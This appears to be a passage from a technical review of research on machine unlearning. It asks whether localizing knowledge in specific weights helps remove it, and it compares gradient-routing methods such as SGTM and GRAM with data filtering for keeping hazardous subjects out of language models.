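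The locations that these methods chose largely fit this account. For 16 facts in Gemma-7B and two similar models, the researchers identified the lookup and extraction components by hand and checked what share of those components' weights each method had selected. Attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs but only 9% of those in the lookup layers. Causal tracing was less one-sided, selecting 30% in the extraction MLPs and 36% in the lookup layers. In a related result, *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that gradients were large in a model's final layers, but training only the last two layers produced poor unlearning.

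To find the lookup layers for athletes, the researchers trained a probe on each layer's activations to predict the athlete's sport. They chose the layers where the probe's accuracy rose steeply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For more varied facts, they used path patching to find the components that write the answer, and then the MLP layers that supply those components with information.

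They then used the same loss to train different locations in the models. The lookup, output-tracing and random locations all contained the same number of weights. In one experiment, they tried to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so guessing would score 25%.

| Weights trained | Basketball, original wording | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
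|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, the models seemed to have forgotten the facts until the format of the question changed. Training the lookup layers removed the facts in both formats. Training all the weights came close, with a multiple-choice score 9 points higher and an MMLU score 2 points lower. Training a good location was therefore only slightly better than training all the weights, and training a poor one was much worse. The result for random locations is hard to interpret because that training barely removed the facts even in the original wording. The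 researchers also reused the learning rate from causal tracing for random locations instead of tuning it.

The advantage was larger when the researchers changed the sport of 16 or 64 individual athletes. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after edits to any other location. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most locations worked about equally well, perhaps because a single general change covers every case.

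For the relearning test, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Since the retraining never included the tested athletes, this shows whether old knowledge returns. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could also still read the true sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits based on output tracing.

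However, the appendix to *Mechanistic Unlearning* describes the random and unrestricted baselines as "competitive" with the lookup layers on relearning. For the more varied facts, retraining recovered no more than 7% with any location, so the test could not show which location worked best. The best-supported conclusion is that output tracing can identify the wrong location. The evidence that lookup layers beat ordinary training of the whole model is weaker and comes mainly from tests that change the question's format.

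### Random locations as a control

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used controlled experiments to test whether finding where knowledge is stored makes removing it work better. According to the summary in *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), training randomly selected regions removed knowledge as well as training the regions that localisation methods had chosen. Lee and colleagues concluded that successful unlearning does not require changing one particular set of weights. *SoK* classifies methods that locate and prune weights as suppression, which restricts what a model says, rather than as removal of what it knows.

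Das and Roy, who developed LOCUS, found a clearer benefit. As a control, they applied the same edit to random module sets of the same size. Editing the modules that LOCUS located generally lowered WMDP accuracy much more when the sets were small or moderate in size. With larger sets, the gap narrowed for several combinations of model and subject.

The gap should narrow if only some modules matter. Suppose 10 of 100 modules are important. A random set of 10 contains one of them on average, while a random set of 60 contains six. An experiment that edits a large share of the network can therefore show no benefit from targeting the located modules, even if targeting would help with a smaller edit. But this control measured accuracy right after the edit, so it doesn't show whether editing the located modules also made the removal last longer.

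Whether a method selects individual weights or whole layers matters, as well as how many weights it selects. *GRAIL* (2025) describes experiments on removing private and copyrighted text, in which the weights most involved in forgetting and those most involved in retention overlapped by up to 61% within a domain. Selecting individual weights balanced the two goals better than selecting whole layers. A layer can therefore be the right place to look for knowledge but too coarse a unit to change safely. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) treats this overlap as a problem separate from location and reports that it increases collateral damage. Even knowing exactly where a model stores dangerous knowledge would not separate that knowledge from harmless knowledge in the same weights.

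### A model whose storage location is known

Researchers usually can't tell whether a localisation method has found the right weights, because they don't know the right answer. Using another localisation method as the standard would only show whether the two agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the storage location before the model learned the information. They used two open models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B:

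1. They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the eligible weights.
2. They continued the models' pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.
3. They kept the profiles that the models had memorised and used three groups for the forget set and three for the retain set.

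The 5% share was close to the minimum. With 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the profiles reliably.

To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues calculated the probability that a random weight from the assigned set shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight from outside it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. They scored each method on several signs of targeting, such as the size of the change and whether it reversed what the model had learned, and used its best score.

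They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit changes MLP layers that earlier causal-tracing research had identified, MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules, and SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, does not restrict training to a chosen location. A fourth method, the oracle, received the true location and applied gradient difference only there. The next table shows the results for removing email addresses. Recall is the share of tokens in the correct answers that the model still predicted.

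| Method | Location precision, 1B | Recall of forget set, 1B | Recall of retain set, 1B | Change in MMLU, 1B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The existing methods changed the right weights only slightly more than the wrong ones. AlphaEdit and MemFlex edit only certain components, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because their precision was no better within those components. SimNPO still removed most of the addresses, but in the larger model it lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points across the four types of personal information. The oracle removed more information and did little damage to either model.

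Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the information. They trained each model to answer questions about a separate set of people, asked about each of 100 forgotten people up to 200 times, and counted how many people's information leaked. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, SimNPO fewer, and the oracle the fewest. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted as well as the oracle, despite its low precision. MemFlex also leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. Since the larger model leaked less with every method, they suspect that their test may be too weak at that size.

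Boglioni and colleagues conclude that even a simple method is effective when the location is precise. The result is encouraging, but the oracle differs from the other methods both in the weights it changes and in its use of gradient difference. Applying gradient difference to the same number of random weights would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the location. The models are also unusual in having a small, separate set of weights for each group of people. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not separate memories this way, in which case no method could find such a set.

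### Stored in one place, easier to change in another

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts by training either some of its original weights or an adapter, so they knew where each fact was stored. A localisation score distinguished the two locations almost perfectly, with a precision of 0.98 on the scale described above. They then tried to remove each of 36 facts twice, once through the original weights and once through an adapter. They kept the method fixed, using the same loss and data and about 6 million trainable weights each time.

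Removing the fact from the adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. The place where a fact was stored was the better place to remove it in only 17 cases. If half the facts were stored in each place, the adapter was the better choice for every fact stored in the original weights. Knowing where a fact was stored was therefore no better than chance for choosing between the two, because the adapter was easier to change wherever the fact was. The experiment covered only these two options, and the researchers did not run a relearning test. As in the example of layers 6 and 9, the adapter might have overridden facts that remained in the original weights.

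Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by what the planned training would do to them. For each group of weights g, they calculate

score(g) = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the forgetting that a small training step in g should cause, R is the expected damage to the retain set, P is the expected damage to other protected behaviour, and N is the expected change on neutral text. The small number ε prevents division by zero. All four are estimated from gradients, much as attribution patching estimates the effect of changing an activation.

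Suppose group A has F = 0.9, R = 0.7, P = 0.2 and N = 0.5, while group B has F = 0.5, R = 0.1, P = 0 and N = 0.5. Ignoring ε, A scores 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and B scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Training A would affect the target more, but B is the better choice because training it does less damage.

They compared this method with ten other ways of choosing MLP weights on the TOFU benchmark, scoring each by the amount of forgetting minus the damage to other abilities. Their method scored higher in 19 of 20 comparisons, but it beat random selection by only 0.005 and 0.007 with the two unlearning losses. Under both losses, random selection beat seven of the other nine baselines, including methods based on activation patching and causal effects. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' result, and it means that beating another localisation method is weak evidence that a location is useful.

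On the LACUNA models, by contrast, random selection came ninth and last out of ten methods. But the better methods probably did not succeed by finding the assigned weights. Qian and colleagues chose whole columns of weight matrices, and LACUNA scatters the assigned weights at random, so each column should contain roughly the same share.

The best location also depended on the loss. On LACUNA, one causal method ranked first with negative preference optimisation but eighth with SimNPO, while a method based on a different kind of attribution rose from eighth to second. With gradient difference, the causal method beat the new method by about 7 points on average, mostly because of its results on birth cities. Qian and colleagues still treat localisation as one input to the decision, along with the loss, the expected damage and the current state of the model.

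### Circuits that move during training

The state of the model matters because training can change the circuit that a developer has located. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, a team that includes the developers of CLUE, tracked this in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained the models on one task while trying to preserve performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and searched for the task's circuit repeatedly along the way. They measured how far the circuit had moved as

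distance = Σₑ |I(e, after) − I(e, before)|

where I(e) is the effect of ablating edge e. They also rescaled the result to make tasks comparable. If one edge's effect falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the distance before rescaling is 1.4, even though the total effect is the same.

Circuits moved on every task, including on examples the model answered correctly before training. Attention components generally moved more than MLP components. The researchers link this to a difference between skills such as induction, which rely more on attention, and factual knowledge, which relies more on MLP layers.

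A circuit found before training may therefore omit parts that the task will need later, and those parts cannot adapt if a developer freezes everything outside the circuit. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues trained only 800 components from the circuit, or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP components. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random set. The circuit began to do better than the random set only when each had 3,000 to 3,500 components, about 80% of the total.

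They also compared unlearning a body of knowledge, WMDP's biology questions, with unlearning a skill, induction:

| Ability removed | Weights trained | Accuracy on removed ability | Accuracy on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random components | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Circuit | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random components | 4.8% | 35.9% |
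| Induction | Circuit | 4.5% | 36.7% |

Chen and colleagues argue that localisation helps with knowledge because MLP circuits move less, and that tests on factual knowledge have made localisation look more useful than it is. The circuit beat random components by 2 points on biology and 0.3 points on induction, which fits their argument, but both differences are small. They could not have been much larger, because biology accuracy was already near the 25% expected from guessing and induction accuracy was below 5%.

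In a further experiment, the researchers trained the whole model, found the circuit in the trained model, then returned to the original model and trained only that circuit's components. On arithmetic, this worked substantially better than training the circuit found in the original model. The method requires a full training run first, so it is not a practical shortcut, but the result suggests that a useful location is one that training the whole model would change.

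A comparison by Chen and colleagues weakens the case that more faithful circuits will lead to better removal. In earlier tests on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Edge Pruning found much more faithful circuits than edge attribution patching. But when Chen and colleagues used the two methods to choose what to train, Edge Pruning scored 74% to attribution patching's 73% on arithmetic, and 84% to its 91% on a pronoun task. The circuits from attribution patching also changed less during training. The researchers suggest that attribution patching better predicts what gradient-based training will change because it relies on gradients itself.

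One possible remedy is to update the location during training. Qian and colleagues tried this by pausing near the end of each run and testing whether to swap up to 10% of the selected weights for others. On LACUNA with gradient difference, six of twelve runs improved and the rest stayed the same. The average gain was only 0.16 on a score of about 102. They allowed only one late revision, so an earlier or larger one might help more.

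### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment located, what it changed and how it judged success:

| Study | How the researchers chose the location | What they changed | Main test of success | Benefit of the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Causal tracing | One MLP layer | Answers after the edit | Did not predict the best layer |
| *Mechanistic Unlearning* | Manual analysis of fact lookup | Several MLP layers | New formats and relearning | Large over output tracing, small over all weights |
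| Das and Roy | Swapping activations | A few modules | Answers after the edit | Clear for small edits |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Known in advance | Individual weights | Answers and later leaks | Usually large, but with no random control |
| Qian and colleagues | Known in advance | An adapter or original weights | Forgetting minus damage | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Circuit discovery | Whole components | Accuracy after training | Little or none over random |

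Changing any of many locations can work when the model is tested right after the change, because a new signal can override a stored fact from almost anywhere. Location should matter more when someone rephrases the question or retrains the model, since an override leaves the fact in place. This explanation fits the results on fact lookup and on email addresses in LACUNA, but not the competitive random baselines in *Mechanistic Unlearning* or SimNPO's resistance to leaking phone numbers, so it is at best incomplete.

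A better search algorithm alone would not solve the problem that output tracing revealed. A faithful circuit for recalling an athlete's sport has to contain both the lookup and the extraction steps, because the model needs both to answer. The circuit's faithfulness therefore doesn't show which step to change. The researchers chose the lookup layers because they understood what those layers did, so the benefit for removal came from interpreting the mechanism as well as finding it.

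None of these experiments combines a known storage location, the same training loss everywhere, random controls of equal size and a strong relearning test. LACUNA makes such an experiment possible, at least for personal information. Boglioni and colleagues also suggest that developers who have to train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the start, which would make the search unnecessary.

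## Can training put a capability in known parts of the model?

A developer could confine knowledge of a dangerous subject to chosen parts of a model, as Boglioni and colleagues did with personal information, and then delete or disable those parts after training. The main technique for this is gradient routing.

The main alternative to this approach is data filtering, which removes text on the subject from the training data. Researchers often treat filtering as the gold standard for removal, but it works only as well as the labels that mark which text to remove.

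### Routing what a model learns

During training, gradients determine how each weight changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiplied some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the text. They replaced an activation a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where m is the mask and stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals a, so the mask doesn't affect the model's output. But the gradient that flows back through a is multiplied by m, so a mask of 0 prevents that text from changing earlier weights by way of a.

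In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they masked the gradients in 13 of the 20 layers so that they could pass through only one of the numbers in the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". The researchers had not routed the other states, so routing one word had also aligned related words with the same number.

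They then tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons, repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general web text, and retrained it for 20 steps on two hazardous documents.

| Text | Original loss | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
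|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| The same, without the 20 routed words | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The final increases correspond to about 20% higher perplexity on hazardous text and 3% on general text. The second row shows that the model became worse at predicting more than just the routed words. But the deletion itself harmed performance slightly more on general text than on hazardous text, and the harm was greater on hazardous text only after the repair. Relearning was also tested with only two documents, which is a very mild test.

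Earlier researchers found that models pruned to remove a concept could quickly relearn it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that this may be because the right parts are so hard to identify after training, and they cite the modest success of circuit discovery as evidence.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Blocking gradients at a neuron protects the weights that lead into it but not the weights that lead out of it. It also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, which disrupts training. SGTM instead computes all the gradients as usual and then discards those for weights that the text should not change.

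In every layer, the researchers set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons for the target subject. The training then depends on the label of the text:

| Text | What the software does | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Discards the gradients for all other weights | Only the designated weights |
| Labelled as harmless | Sets the designated weights to zero while the model runs | All the other weights |
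| Unlabelled | Trains as usual | All weights |

Training on harmless text with the designated weights at zero prepares the model for their deletion.

The researchers first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish. To imitate labelling errors, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With 1% unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, and clearly better than a filter that missed the same 1%. However, the model's English was only as good as the imperfectly filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

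The second experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, and the target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, so the labels missed some of it, as they would in practice. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

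Each final loss was converted into the percentage of training computation effectively lost. A figure of 95% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 5% of its usual training computation.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

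SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. It damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one. It reduced general knowledge by as much as cutting training compute by 5% would. The filtered models gained general knowledge because the training time saved on biology went to other subjects.

SGTM also held up well in a relearning test. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps after SGTM, 350 after strict filtering, 325 after weak filtering and only 50 after RMU, the unlearning method introduced with WMDP. SGTM's result was not simply due to a weaker model. It took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model even when the filtered models were stopped early to match its general knowledge. But its loss fell faster at first,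 which suggests that some of the biology was only superficially removed.

These models are tiny, and the researchers measured loss rather than the ability to do anything dangerous. Biology also probably made up a larger share of the training text than a hazardous subject would.

### A separate module for each subject

Some users have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. A vaccine researcher, for example, might need a model with knowledge of virology that the public version should lack. If developers filtered the training data, they would have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which need only one training run.

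GRAM adds several small MLPs, called modules, beside the main MLP in each layer. The output of the layer is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main MLP, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. On text about virology, the main MLP and the virology module both run. The training always updates the module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time.

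In tests on children's stories, where story topics stood in for capabilities, never updating the shared weights on a topic's text removed the topic most cleanly. Always updating them gave the best performance on the topics the researchers wanted to keep, but left much more of the removed topics behind. The main experiments used an update probability between these extremes, either 0.3 or 0.5.

For a realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a private codebase. Each subject made up 0.25% of the text. They scored the result by compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. The score should be near 1 for capabilities the model is meant to keep and as low as possible for those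 removed.

GRAM closely matched five separately filtered models, one with no special subject and one for each subject, with a fifth of their total training. It also matched filtering in relearning tests, though these used little text. In the test on children's stories, retraining raised the average ratio on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. For MaxEnt, which removes knowledge from a finished model, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so the model recovered almost all of the removed knowledge.

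The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and both methods removed more of the unwanted subjects in larger models. A likely reason is that small models improve on virology mainly by learning how language works in general, which other text also teaches them. Larger models gain more from learning virology itself, so they lose more without it. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. GRAM's score for retained virology at 5 billion parameters was also unusually high because the researchers changed how they combined batches of text.

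A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds an adapter for each subject, did about as well, so gradient routing was not essential to these results. But combining adapters made the model worse, whereas several GRAM modules could be on at once without harming each other. GRAM also worked much better when labels were missing.

Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by removing half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled text as harmless, and both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to remove. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, but it scored 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.99 for filtering. The researchers had to resize the modules to get this result.

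### Why unlabelled text can end up in the right place

Unlabelled text can change any weight, but much of it doesn't spread the subject through the whole model. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation, which they call absorption. Labelled text first creates useful features in the designated parts, and those features also help the model predict related text that has no label. The model's errors on that text are then smaller, so training does less to make the other parts learn the same thing.

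Suppose the right output is 1, the designated part of the model supplies a, the rest supplies b, and the loss is (1 − a − b)². The gradient for b is −2(1 − a − b), which has size 2 when a and b are both 0. If training on labelled text has raised a to 0.9 while b is still 0, an unlabelled example gives b a gradient of size 0.2, so the rest of the model learns a tenth as fast. A model trained on filtered data has no designated part, so every example that the filter misses has its full effect on b.

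This explanation works only if the designated part is on when the model reads unlabelled text. By comparison, DEMix, an older design, runs only one module per layer at a time. When Cloud and colleagues left some of the target text unlabelled, deleting DEMix's designated module did not remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much escapes. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, to find out how much Spanish text would produce a given loss. They then defined

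leakage = (Spanish text an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish text that SGTM used)

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens. After deletion, it retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore about 0.007, compared with 1 by definition for filtering. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

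These figures may be too low. Deleting parts of a model can make it assign extremely small probabilities to some words, which raises the loss without removing knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in their other experiments but not in this one. Spanish is also much easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

They also looked for absorption directly by measuring the gradients from unlabelled text in a trained SGTM model. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text mostly changed the designated weights and English text mostly changed the others. But the other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone doesn't explain the low leakage. Roland and colleagues still describe absorption in GRAM as a hypothesis.

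### Better filters

Filtering can work better than it did in these comparisons, where the filters removed whole articles or datasets. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and relearning medicine took 13 times as much text as it did after RMU.

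Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still work if it errs on the side of removing too much text, provided the developer has enough computation for training. This weakens the case for routing, though such a classifier also discards more harmless text.

The researchers used interpretability to label the tokens, without finding a circuit. They selected about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder for another model, Gemma 2 9B, and marked the tokens that strongly activated those features. They then trained a small classifier on these labels.

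### What routing cannot reach

Gradient routing lets developers know where a subject is stored but not how the model uses it. The virology module might contain many mechanisms, and explaining them would still require circuit discovery or something like it. Routing also can't cleanly separate abilities that overlap. If making vaccines and making weapons depend on the same knowledge, deleting the module removes both abilities, just as cutting a shared part of a circuit would. And a model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be able to use it when someone supplies it in a prompt.

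Routing has to happen during training, so it can't remove what a finished model has already learned. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied it to existing models of up to 32 billion parameters by adding neurons and training only those. Deleting some of the added neurons removed most or all of an unwanted behaviour learned in this later training, including forms that the researchers' detector had missed. The original weights stayed frozen, so they kept whatever they had learned before.

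A developer must also know in advance which ability to isolate and be able to label some examples of it. Absorption can then extend those labels to related text. An ability might also develop from text that doesn't mention it. Rathi and Radford note that some training text improves a model's abilities in a subject without containing knowledge of that subject. If the developer discovered such an ability only after training, they would have to train a new model or look for the parts responsible in the old one.
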